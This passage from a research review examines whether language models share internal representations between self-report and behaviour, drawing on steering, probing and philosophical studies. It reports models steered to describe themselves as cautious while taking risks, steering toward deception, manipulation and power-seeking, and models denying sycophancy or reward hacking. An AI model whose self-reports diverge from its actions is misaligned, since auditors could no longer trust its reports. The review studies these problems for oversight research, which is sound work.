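In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) varied moral goodness separately from grammatical correctness and price. They wrote sentences about good and bad acts, some with varying numbers of grammatical errors and others that mention an irrelevant object of varying price. Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated on these sentences (0.05), but in Qwen2.5-7B, scores along the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.75 at layer 21.

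Moral content affected scores along the grammatical direction, but grammatical errors had no significant effect on scores along the moral one. The first effect is surprising because the grammatical direction came from contrasts such as "I go to the store" and "I goes to the store", which have no moral content. Removing a correlation from the training examples is therefore not always enough to separate two concepts, because the model's own directions for them can overlap.

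The correlation between morality and price was positive in early layers (0.37) and negative at layer 17 (−0.80), so the relation between two directions can also reverse across layers. Reversing the moral component in the activations raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Cho and colleagues reversed the component because removing it didn't give reliable effects.

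*Echoes of Deeds* (2026) has evidence that a direction can track something more specifically moral than general favourability. It compares a direction from a model's moral history with one from histories that are favourable but morally irrelevant. At equal strength, the moral direction shifted the log odds of a moral choice more in 15 of 16 combinations of model and steering sign. In five models, a direction computed without one area of decisions still shifted choices in that area as intended. General favourability can't fully explain these effects. They are compatible with the 14-model study, which also found a small specifically moral component but measured verdicts rather than choices.

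A direction can be fairly stable across datasets because the datasets share telltale words, so high cosines between sources don't establish what the direction tracks. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) tests a probe direction that separates questions about moral rules from questions about consequences. Leaving out one of four data sources gave directions with cosines of 0.731–0.900 to the direction from all four. Any two of these directions share most of their training data, which raises the cosine. On questions rewritten to remove the original templates' wording, the probe scored 0.594, while a simple keyword search scored 0.750.

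Studies that divide morality into parts also disagree about how the parts relate. Moral foundations theory, from psychology, distinguishes concerns such as care, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that the directions for care and sanctity formed the most consistent pair. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) instead found these two relatively isolated in most of its 14 models, while loyalty and authority nearly coincided. The results may disagree because the first study contrasted each concern with neutral sentences and the second with social norms, though the studies also used different models.

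Reblitz-Richardson also compared directions for single concerns with directions for dilemmas between two of them. The dilemma directions lay mostly outside the plane spanned by their two component directions. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this to mean that the model represents the conflict itself, but each dilemma direction came from only 20 scenarios, so part of the difference may be noise. The directions for the six concerns had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that general emotional intensity could produce this similarity.

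Very few studies test whether a moral direction still holds when the context changes. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model's moral processing depends on how a question frames the situation, but the study only observed one model on 54 prompts, without intervening. None of these studies tests a frozen moral direction across chat templates, token positions and conversation turns, as researchers have done for truth. The closest result is the ethics direction that reversed under the opposite-day prompt, which was designed to call for the opposite of the moral answer.

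## Steering experiments on self-report and behaviour

A low cosine similarity between self-report and behaviour directions is ambiguous, so Kocielnik and colleagues used steering as a more direct test. They added the same vector to a model's activations while it answered questionnaires and while it made risky choices, then checked whether its answers and choices both changed.

Earlier studies had compared only what models say and what they choose. Giving a model a persona, for example, changed how it described its self-control but not how many cards it turned over in a gambling game. Kocielnik and colleagues set out three accounts that fit such results:

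- The model computes self-report and behaviour from different internal representations.
- It uses one representation for both, but the process that produces a rating reads it differently from the process that produces an action.
- The gap is an artefact of elicitation. A questionnaire item and a task prompt may put the model in such different states that comparing the answers reveals nothing about how it represents the trait.

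### Nine ways to extract a risk direction

The researchers extracted directions with nine methods in four families, which differ in what they use to represent risk-seeking. Each method contrasts this with its risk-averse opposite, such as an order to turn over very few cards.

| Family | Method | Risk-seeking side of the contrast | Where the researchers read activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Task-Command | Order to take maximum risks in the game | Last token before the choice |
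| Task instructions | Task-Intent | Stated intention to follow a gain-seeking strategy in the game | Last token before the choice |
| Own choices | Choice-Contrast | Game boards on which the model would turn over more cards | Last token before the choice |
| Own choices | Choice-Probe | Similar boards, with a logistic probe | Last token before the choice |
| Risk dispositions | Risk-Domains | Description of someone who gambles, speculates and goes skydiving | Neutral text |
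| Risk dispositions | Thrill-Seeking | Description of someone who seeks thrills and is easily bored | Neutral text |
| Risk dispositions | Risk-Persona | The model's replies while it plays a bold character | The replies |
| Big-Five profiles | OCEAN-Profile | Description of an open, outgoing, careless, disagreeable and calm person | Neutral text |
| Big-Five profiles | OCEAN-Composed | Sum of five directions, one per trait | Neutral text |

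The Big Five, psychology's standard personality dimensions, are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People who take more risks tend to score high on openness and extraversion and low on the other three, so the last family describes a risk-taker without mentioning risk.

Two games measure behaviour. In the Columbia Card Task, the model learns how many of 32 face-down cards carry a penalty and how much it can win or lose, then states how many cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, every pump of a balloon earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and wipes out the earnings. The model again commits to a number in advance. The score for both games is

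log P(more than half the maximum) − log P(half the maximum or less)

One self-report questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory, has 44 statements about personality, none of which mentions risk. The other, DOSPERT, asks how likely the respondent is to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income on horse races. The researchers score it in the same way, by comparing the probabilities of high and low ratings. They read all these probabilities from a single pass, so the model never reasons or writes out an answer.

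The steering experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. Steering added ασ*v* to the activation at every token position in eight or nine middle layers. Here *v* is the direction scaled to length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the model's activations along *v*, and α sets the strength. Each test was run with both +α and −α, and the swing is the difference between the two scores.

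The researchers used eight random directions in each model as controls. They divided each swing by the standard deviation of the random swings for the same model and outcome. An effect passed the control if it was more than 3.5 of these standard deviations above the random average, in the intended direction. Each effect is an average over 20 conditions, which varied the steered layers, the wording or construction of the direction, and an unrelated persona in the prompt.

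### Which directions moved which answers

A cell in this table is one combination of method, model and outcome, and swings are in standard deviations of the random controls.

| Source of direction | Behaviour cells that cleared the control | Median behaviour swing | Self-report cells that cleared the control | Median self-report swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | – | 1.8 |
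| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 on the Big Five Inventory, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| Trait descriptions | 0 of 40 | 0.7 for risk dispositions, 0.4 for Big-Five profiles | 31 of 40 | 6.6 for risk dispositions, 8.9 for Big-Five profiles |

Steering with trait descriptions made the models describe themselves as more risk-taking but hardly affected their choices. Steering with directions derived from their own choices changed what they chose but hardly affected how they described themselves. The intervals around the two small behaviour medians exclude zero, so trait descriptions may have a slight effect on choices, but it is no larger than the effect of many random directions. The DOSPERT figure of 33.4 is less reliable than the others because, on that questionnaire, the shifts produced by random directions were a poor measure of how strongly each model responds to steering in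 general.

These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of a shared representation. Suppose that one direction *d* is the only route by which steering reaches either answer, and that both answers respond to it in proportion:

self-report swing = a (v · d)

behaviour swing = b (v · d)

The ratio of the behaviour swing to the self-report swing is then *b*/*a* for every vector *v*, even if self-report responds much more strongly than behaviour. But the measured ratio, in raw log odds, was 13.5 for the models' own choices and 0.06 for trait descriptions, more than a 200-fold difference. At least one of the answers must therefore also depend on something else, though the two could still share a component.

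Steering doesn't fully rule out the elicitation account. The added vector is the same in both settings, but the prompts differ, and a model may use the same vector differently in different contexts. Lampinen and colleagues saw this within a single conversation, where one steering vector had opposite effects before and after a discussion of chakras.

Extraction position is also a concern, because the directions that moved behaviour all came from the token just before a choice in the game, while those that moved only self-report came from other text. Kocielnik and colleagues reply that position alone isn't enough to move behaviour, because the task-instruction directions came from that token too and lost most of their effect on behaviour after surface cues were removed. This is a fair point, but the study doesn't include the clearest test, which would be to use trait descriptions read at the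 same token.

As another check, the researchers gave the models the original texts as system prompts. This had about 11 times the effect of steering at the main strength, and it ranked the methods in a similar order (rank correlation 0.62). To compare the two outcomes, they computed the behavioural share of each effect:

b / (|b| + |s|)

Here *b* and *s* are the behaviour and self-report swings. The median share was 0.51 for task instructions and 0.15 for trait descriptions, so the gap also appears without steering, but both shares were higher than under steering (0.12 and 0.04). Prompts with trait descriptions apparently affect choices more than the vectors extracted from them do.

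The researchers raised the steering strength α from 0.5 to 8, but the gap between self-report and behaviour remained. The average effect of trait descriptions on behaviour never exceeded 1.3 standard deviations of the controls. In Qwen, some of the risk-seeking directions made the model more cautious in the card game.

### Taking risks and choosing large numbers

Task instructions seem to be the exception, since their directions change both self-report and behaviour. But in these games, a riskier choice is always a larger number, so a direction from "take maximum risks" might work by making the model more likely to choose large numbers.

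To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for surface cues. One contrasts the instruction "Always turn over many cards" with the same instruction for few cards. Others capture large numbers in unrelated statements, the vocabulary of the games, the rating format and agreement with questionnaire items. The researchers removed these directions from each steering vector and measured what share of its effect remained.

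| Source of direction | Outcome | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Behaviour | 32% |
| Own choices | Behaviour | 74% |
| Task instructions, risk dispositions and Big-Five profiles | Self-report | 64–66% |

After the removal, task instructions did not pass the behaviour control at any strength. The 32% figure depends on how one averages over models and methods. Dividing the average remaining effect by the average original effect gives 14%.

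Most of the loss came from the cues about quantity. On its own, the "many cards" direction shifted behaviour in the card game by 2.9 log odds, compared with 1.9 for the direction from the instruction to take maximum risks. In all four models, the direction from this instruction was also closer to the "many cards" direction than to the direction from the stated intention to seek gains.

The researchers call these cues shortcuts, though they acknowledge that the cues may be part of the policy the instruction asks for. In the card game, a player takes risks by turning over many cards, so the risky answer is also the larger number on every trial. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the two. Truth and the prescribed answer agreed in the same way on Jayabahu's ally trials. A version that asked how many cards to leave face down would help, because the risky answer would then be the smaller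 number.

The order and the stated intention both tell the model to take risks in the same game, and the researchers read both at the same token, yet the cosines between their directions were only 0.10–0.38. This makes it less surprising that the directions for self-report and behaviour were nearly perpendicular. The statistical test of the separation also has little power. Its seven directions allow only 21 ways of assigning the labels, so the p-value could not have been lower than 0.048.

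### Removing a direction from the vector or from the model

Two steering vectors can be perpendicular where the researchers inject them and still work through the same later computation. Kocielnik and colleagues looked for this by removing directions in two places. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions to remove. They either edited the steering vector before adding it,

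v ← v − Σᵢ (v · qᵢ) qᵢ

or edited the model's activations at every layer and token position while it ran,

h ← h − Σᵢ (h · qᵢ) qᵢ

Suppose that *v* has no component along q₁ when the researchers add it, but a later layer converts part of *v* into q₁, and the answer depends on q₁. Removing q₁ from *v* then changes nothing, but removing it from the activations as soon as the model creates it blocks the effect.

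The table shows how much of each effect remained after the removal of other families that move the same outcome.

| Source of direction | Outcome | Removed from the vector | Removed from the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Behaviour | 92% | 61% |
| Own choices | Behaviour | 92% | 40% |
| Risk dispositions | Self-report | 72% | 38% |
| Big-Five profiles | Self-report | 76% | 32% |

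The losses are much larger when the researchers edit the activations, which suggests that vectors with little overlap at injection later depend on some of the same directions. But these figures are for families that change the same outcome, so they are evidence of shared processing within self-report and within behaviour, not between the two.

Removing the families linked to one outcome changed the effect on the other only slightly, which supports a separation between self-report and behaviour at the point of injection. Removing the self-report families from the behaviour vectors left 97% of the behavioural effect for task instructions and 92% for own choices. Removing the behaviour-moving family from the task-instruction vectors left 102% of their effect on self-report.

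The similarity between later layers may have little to do with risk. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the twelve surface-cue directions from the activations during the questionnaires, steering almost completely stopped working, whereas removing twelve random directions had hardly any effect. But removing the surface cues also changed the models' answers without steering, so they warn that the removal may have disrupted the models' ability to produce a rating at all.

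They also combined directions that change behaviour with directions that change self-report. When both components pushed the same way, reported and actual risk-taking moved together in 91% of cases. When one component was reversed, they moved in opposite directions in 77.4% of cases (69–89% depending on the model), up from 8.5% before the reversal. Any link between the two is therefore too weak to prevent them from diverging. A model in this state can describe itself as cautious while choosing more risk, which would mislead an auditor who relied on its self-report.

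### Behaviour may have no common direction either

Directions derived from a model's own choices in one game retained 7% of their effect in the other game (95% interval 3–13%). For example, a direction from choices in the balloon game shifted the log odds by 1.63 in that game and by 0.03 in the card game.

If a direction from one risky game doesn't affect choices in another, its failure to affect a questionnaire isn't evidence of a particular gap between self-report and behaviour. The models may have no general representation of risk-taking that both games use. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study that found a similar pattern in people. Scores on different risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but behavioural tasks correlated weakly with the questionnaires and with each other.

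The own-choice directions may represent how favourable a board seems rather than a willingness to take risks. They come from comparing boards on which the model would turn over many cards with boards on which it would turn over few, and these boards probably also differ in how favourable they are, for instance in the number of penalty cards. Steering might then make a board seem more favourable without making the model bolder. This would explain both the strong effect in one game and the lack of effect on the other game or the questionnaires.

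The balloon results also warrant some caution because the models rarely began their answer to that prompt with a bare number. The scores therefore use only about 4% of the probability, compared with at least 98% for the card game and the questionnaires.

The study covers one trait in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and each behaviour is a single decision. One of the models is a version of Ministral trained to reason before answering, but the tests measured its immediate answers. Models that reason could also connect self-report and behaviour by writing down a view of themselves and then acting on it, which the experiment can't detect.

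### Agents that don't follow their own value estimates

A model's internal assessment can also differ from its action when no questionnaire is involved. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models acting as agents represent which action is better when they choose a worse one. They tested two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B in a 5 × 5 maze, where the agent sees only neighbouring cells, and in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

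In the maze, the value of a move was the negative of the shortest remaining distance to the goal, based on what the agent had seen so far. In WebShop, the researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue from there 40 times and averaging the final rewards. They trained linear probes to predict which action was better, then compared the probes' choices with the agent's.

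| Environment | Probe right, agent wrong | Agent right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 34.2–58.3% | 0.1–1.8% |
| WebShop | 39.8–43.9% | 8.3–12.7% |

Agents thus often chose the worse action even though their activations contained enough information to identify the better one. It is less certain that they had evaluated the actions. The probe was trained on correct values, so it may have computed its estimates from information about walls and positions that the model itself never combined. However, the maze probe was accurate even when a known wall forced a detour and moving towards the goal would fail.

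Steering along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects on the agents' choices. A second method, which Luo and colleagues call Natural Value Transport, worked better, especially in later layers. It learns how activations change when the values of the available actions change. If Δhᵢ is the difference in activations for comparison *i* and Δvᵢ the difference in value, it finds the *B* that minimises

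Σᵢ wᵢ ‖Δhᵢ − B Δvᵢ‖² + λ‖B‖²

where wᵢ weights the comparisons and λ keeps *B* small. In WebShop, where each value difference is a single number, the solution points along Σᵢ wᵢ Δvᵢ Δhᵢ, a weighted sum of natural activation differences. This makes it a close relative of the difference of means, so its advantage fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that good probe directions are often poor for steering.

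With this method, the smaller Qwen model's success rate over 100 mazes rose from 14% to 30%, and the larger model's average WebShop reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452. Steering could therefore improve the agents' choices, even though the probe direction had only a weak effect. Some of the gain in the maze may come from a safeguard that replaced invalid moves with the best-scoring valid one.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B in a larger maze, where it had to collect a key and open a door. The model saw the whole maze and reasoned in text before each move. In three cases they describe, the model chose to move into a wall, even though it correctly reported in a separate run that the wall blocked that direction. These reports are about the maze rather than the model's own traits, but they show that a correct report doesn't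 guarantee a matching action.

To measure such mismatches more generally, they defined the belief–action gap as

R = max E[V(a′)] − E[V(a)]

where *a* is the chosen move, a′ ranges over all possible moves, and the expected values use the location and other facts that probes decode from the activations. The gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, even though the decoded location became less precise. But the researchers had to infer the values *V* from the model's own moves, and these values predicted new moves with only 29.2% accuracy before reasoning and 45.2% after it, where guessing among four moves would give 25%. Part of the fall may reflect better value estimates and not more consistent actions.

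The researchers then tried to change the next move by editing activations at the last 12 or so reasoning tokens. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as random directions. Replacing the full activations at those tokens with activations from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. Changing the text was far more effective. When they combined a prompt with reasoning from another decision, the model gave an average probability of 0.60–0.67 to the move the reasoning had led to and 0.13–0.17 to the original move.

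Okcu and colleagues don't conclude that the model doesn't use what a probe can decode. The probe at this location predicted how decided the model was, while the steering was meant to change which move it chose, so the test doesn't directly compare reading and using the same information. The model could also still use its earlier reasoning, which the edit left in place. The strong effect of the text is a reason to test self-report in models that write out their reasoning as well as in those that answer immediately.

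### Does steering recreate a natural state?

Even when a vector has the intended effect, the model may not use it as it would use its own representation of the trait. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) began with a case where they could check this. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one, including a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They then changed the internal value of this bit at one written state, without changing the text.

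If the edit changed the state, the model should apply the next move to the new value. It did so in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, which would not happen if the edit merely favoured a particular answer.

They then tested function vectors, a steering method that averages the outputs of selected attention heads over examples of a task. The prompt contained examples with mismatched answers, such as a Spanish word next to the wrong English one, and the researchers used the vector to try to restore the correct task. They scored each intervention as a percentage of the effect of copying the last token's activations, at the chosen layer and all later ones, from a prompt with correct examples.

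| Change at the last token in one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector at the size of the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the steering vector at full strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |

The natural difference is the distance between the activations under the correct and mismatched prompts. At full strength, the vector was 77 times as long as this difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In these cases, steering changed the answer without recreating the model's normal activation at that layer. In Qwen, several other task-related vectors of the same length worked slightly better than the intended one, so a vector that works may not be specific to its task.

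Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, which they chose because steering worked well there. The natural state could also be spread over several tokens or layers. Copying a single activation would then fail even if the model used that state.

The objection about size applies less to the risk experiment. At the main steering strength, each push equals one standard deviation of the model's ordinary activations along the direction, though pushes at eight or nine layers add up. However, Kocielnik and colleagues didn't test whether the steered activations match those that occur when the model takes risks without steering. Their results show which answers a vector can change, but not which representation the model normally uses to produce them.

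### Deception and other traits

Steering studies of honesty and related traits can't show how steering affects other kinds of output if they measure only one. For example, Golechha and Dao's dishonesty direction changed the advice a model gave about lying, but giving such advice is different from lying in a task.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested a much wider range of 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including deception, manipulation and power-seeking. GPT-4.1 scored each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expressed the trait. Steering averaged 71.3 on the misaligned behaviours, about the same as prompting (69.4). This shows that steering can make text more deceptive or manipulative in tone or content, but a single score doesn't distinguish a model that describes itself as manipulative from one that manipulates the user.

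Across the 50 behaviours, the distance between the positive and negative examples' activations didn't predict how well steering worked (correlation −0.045). A large distance for honesty would therefore be a poor reason to expect steering along its direction to change behaviour. Steering also reduced the average coherence score to 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, so some changes in behaviour may come with a general loss of quality. Bas and Novak found that as steering became stronger, coherence fell steadily, while the expression of most traits first rose and then declined. A test of honesty in both self-report and behaviour would need to check coherence separately for each, since a steering strength that leaves questionnaire ratings intact could still disrupt a longer task.

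## What varying directions imply for a representation shared by self-report and action

Researchers usually test the shared-representation claim by comparing the directions for self-report and behaviour. This comparison is inconclusive because the directions can differ even if the model uses one representation for both, and can match even if it doesn't. What a difference implies depends on what "one representation" means.

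### Four readings of the claim

Let *z* be a number for how strongly a model currently favours honesty, which a persona, an instruction or further training could change. From strongest to weakest, the claim could mean:

1. Same vector: the model stores *z* along one direction, both when it answers a questionnaire and when it chooses in a task.
2. Same subspace: the model stores *z* in the same few dimensions in both settings, but the exact direction within them may differ.
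3. Same variable, different vectors: the model computes *z* once, then stores it along one direction for self-report and along an unrelated one for decisions.
4. Common cause: self-report depends on one variable and behaviour on another, and the two tend to agree because the same training or prompt shapes both.

If the model uses the same vector for self-report and action, one probe can monitor both. If it uses different vectors for the same variable, researchers need two probes, but self-reports can still be informative about behaviour. If self-report and action only have a common cause, they don't share a representation. They may still agree for as long as the cause affects both, but training that improves a model's answers about honesty won't necessarily change its behaviour.

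The best evidence that self-report and action share a vector comes from fine-tuning. After training on a narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, some models can describe that behaviour without being trained to describe it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a single vector to the activations reproduces the effect of the fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuning may itself work by adding roughly the same vector on every prompt, so the result is weak evidence about values the model already had. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites earlier work in which such effects weaken when the behaviour depends on a trigger. The added vector could also affect two separate variables, one behind self-report and one behind action.

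Testing the same-subspace reading requires more than two directions, because any two directions lie in a common plane. It would be supported if ten directions from different questionnaires and tasks all lay close to one plane. Kocielnik and colleagues found signs of a shared subspace within self-report. The vectors based on risk dispositions kept most of their effect on questionnaires when the researchers removed one other self-report family at a time, but only 7% when they removed the others together (95% interval −11% to 25%). The vectors that move behaviour lost little of their effect when the researchers removed the self-report families, so this subspace doesn't seem to extend to behaviour.

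### The argument for sharing

The simplest argument for a shared representation has two premises:

1. A direction decodes the value from activations during self-report.
2. A direction decodes the value from activations during decisions.
3. Therefore, one representation of the value serves both.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that probes matter to theories that treat representation as a matter of carrying information, because a successful probe is evidence that the activations carry the information. Even on these theories, where the premises can look sufficient, they establish only that the value is represented in each setting. The representations could still differ, just as smoke and a rising thermometer are different things that both carry information about a fire.

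The premises allow a separate probe in each setting, so the two probes may have found different variables that the researcher calls by the same name. A model can hold several decodable variables at once. In the Mistral model that Jayabahu trained on the ally and rival game, one probe decoded the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000 and another decoded the prescribed letter with an AUROC of 0.975, both from the same layer and token. Applying one frozen probe in both settings would be a better test.

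A frozen probe can still succeed by detecting a cue shared by both tasks, such as a preference for large numbers in the risk questionnaire and the card game.

A probe may also decode information that the model doesn't use. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory where it was printed, though a person navigating with the map doesn't use that information. Activations could likewise carry information about honesty merely because the prompt mentions it, without that information affecting what the model says or does.

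The argument is much stronger if a single frozen probe works in both settings and still works after researchers separate the obvious cues, and if steering along its direction changes both outputs. Even then it isn't conclusive, as the small numerical example below shows.

### The argument against sharing

The opposite argument is just as short:

1. The directions for self-report and behaviour are nearly perpendicular.
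2. If one representation served both, the directions would be similar.
3. Therefore, self-report and behaviour share no representation.

The second premise holds only if a shared representation means the same vector, and even then only if the estimates are precise and use a common coordinate frame. Noisy estimates of the same direction can have a low cosine similarity, and so can directions from two layers if the frame rotates between them. The premise also fails if the model reads out the same variable differently when it produces a rating than when it chooses an action, which is one of the three accounts Kocielnik and colleagues set out.

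The conclusion is also too sweeping, since two outputs can be linked even if the vectors that move them don't overlap. When Kocielnik and colleagues combined a behaviour direction with a reversed self-report direction, the rate at which the two outputs diverged fell by 3.8 percentage points for each additional standard deviation by which the behaviour direction alone shifted self-report. Removing the geometric overlap between the directions beforehand hardly changed the results. This suggests a weak link that doesn't depend on similar vectors, though the link could lie in how the models produce numerical answers rather than in how they represent risk.

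Selective steering, as in the risk-taking experiments, is better evidence against a shared representation than low cosine similarity is. But we would also expect selective steering if the model stores one variable along different vectors.

### Two examples in which cosine misleads

Suppose that *z* is +1 when a model favours honesty and −1 when it doesn't. An early layer computes *z*, and a later layer stores it in an activation with two entries. A questionnaire prompt makes the later layer use the first entry, and a task prompt makes it use the second:

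self-report: h = z (1, 0)

decision: h = z (0, 1)

In the questionnaire, the model calls itself honest if the first entry is positive. In the task, it acts honestly if the second entry is positive. The difference of means is (2, 0) for the questionnaire and (0, 2) for the task, so their cosine is 0. Adding the questionnaire direction to the decision activation (0, −1) gives (2, −1), and the model still acts dishonestly. Yet the self-report and the action depend on the same variable, and changing it in the early layer would change both.

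Now suppose that the model uses the first entry in both settings, but for different things. During self-report the entry holds *s*, which is +1 if the context makes honesty sound desirable. During a decision it holds *b*, which is +1 if the honest option pays better. In each setting, the model's answer follows the sign of the entry. The following four cases are equally common:

| *s* | *b* | Self-report | Action |
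|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Honest | Honest |
| +1 | −1 | Honest | Dishonest |
| −1 | +1 | Dishonest | Honest |
| −1 | −1 | Dishonest | Dishonest |

Both differences of means are (2, 0), so their cosine is 1, but the self-report gives no information about the action. The other standard tests are just as misleading:

| Test | One variable, two vectors | Two variables, one vector |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the directions | 0 | 1 |
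| AUROC of the self-report probe on actions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Effect of the self-report direction on action | None | Changes it |
| Self-report and action agree | Always | In half the cases |

The second example could arise if a model uses the same direction for favourable answers to any question. The general direction for good and bad that Liga and colleagues found in moral verdicts could plausibly be such a direction. In such a model, a vector that changes both self-report and behaviour might do so only by making favourable answers more likely.

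Agreement between self-report and action is the only row in the table that supports the correct conclusion in both examples. But a common cause can also produce agreement, even without a shared representation. To rule that out, a researcher would have to change the variable before the model stores it in either form and check whether both outputs change too.

### What agreement between outputs can show

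In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for a shared variable, in this case a belief about an uncertain fact, using only a model's outputs. They took 500 cases from each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked the model 16 questions, some about how likely an outcome was and others about a decision that depended on it.

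They assumed that each case has a single degree of belief *z*, between 0 and 1, and that yes/no decision *j* follows

logit P(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Here αⱼ and βⱼ give each question its own threshold and sensitivity. Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from a model's stated probabilities and used it to predict the decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the stated probabilities. For highly capable models, the concordance index, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values, was 0.8–0.95. Replacing *z* with a two-dimensional variable didn't detectably improve the predictions.

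Less capable models were harder to predict, and their answers could look contradictory even when they seemed to depend on one variable. For example, a model might call an event 60% likely and still reject a bet on it at 2:1 odds. In the formula, this happens if the threshold for betting doesn't match the scale of the stated probabilities. Contradictory outputs are therefore weak evidence of separate representations.

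This is good evidence that one number can summarise what a model says and decides about a case, but it doesn't show where in the model that number is, or that the model computes it only once. Every prompt about a patient contains the same clinical facts, so two separate calculations could agree because they start from the same information. This explanation is less likely because a second dimension didn't help, as it should have if the calculations' errors differed much. The study also concerns beliefs about patients, players and experiments, not the model's own values.

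Smolin and Wilder take their approach from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as rational predicts its actions well enough. On this view, whether a model has a belief doesn't depend on which vectors store it. Knowing the vectors still helps predict whether a probe or a steering vector will work in a new setting.

Results are much less favourable when models are asked about their own conduct. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied twelve model configurations on nine evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy, reward hacking and lying under pressure. In the sycophancy evaluation, they measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked the model to predict its own rates. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction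 and the model's measured behaviour.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
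| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The model predicted its behaviour no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general, so the correlation of 0.24 is not good evidence that its self-reports draw on the same values as its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that self-reports mostly express a theory of how AI assistants behave. This fits the common-cause reading, in which similar training may give models similar habits and a similar picture of what assistants do. Self-report and behaviour could then agree to some extent without sharing a representation of the model's own values.

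The low correlations don't rule out a shared representation. To predict how often it will give in to pressure, a model must forecast its own behaviour as well as have a value, and it may fail at the forecast. In some evaluations, the models denied the behaviour almost every time. If every prediction is 0%, the self-reports can't correlate with behaviour, even if the model's activations distinguish the situations well.

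### Uniformity and use

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. These criteria help identify which claims about representation a changed direction counts against.

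Harding holds that an activation is informative only relative to a way of decoding it, so neither numerical example is paradoxical. Two perpendicular vectors can have the same content if later layers decode them differently, and a change in decoding between settings can give one vector two contents.

Harding's test of use is stricter than ordinary steering. A researcher edits the activation so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for all other properties keep their predictions. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using the information. The test covers every plausible probe because later layers may not read along the direction the researcher extracted. Other properties must be preserved because an edit aimed at honesty might also damage the model's ability to follow the question. Harding acknowledges that real experiments can only approximate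 this test. For the shared-representation claim, a researcher would need to run it on both self-reports and decisions, and positive results on both still wouldn't show whether the model uses one representation or two.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for treating an internal state as a belief:

- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer.
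- Coherence: they stay consistent when a sentence is reworded or combined with others.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way that suits a belief, to determine its output.

All four criteria are matters of degree. Uniformity is the most relevant to varying directions. Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that reverses between subjects as a different method of decoding, so a truth direction that ranks answers correctly on science and backwards on chakras would score low on uniformity. They wrote the criterion for differences in subject matter, such as cities and numbers. Applying it to self-report and behaviour is a further step, but a natural one, because in both cases a researcher who finds the representation in one place wants to decode it in another.

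A representation can be uniform without using the same vector everywhere. Probes for logically complex sentences work better at later layers, and Herrmann and Levinstein argue that beliefs stored at different layers could still be highly uniform if researchers had a general rule for where to look. By the same reasoning, a value stored along different vectors could be uniform if a rule predicted how the vector changes from a questionnaire to a task. The rule would have to predict the direction for prompts that weren't used to construct it. Otherwise, a list with a separate direction for every prompt would count as a rule.

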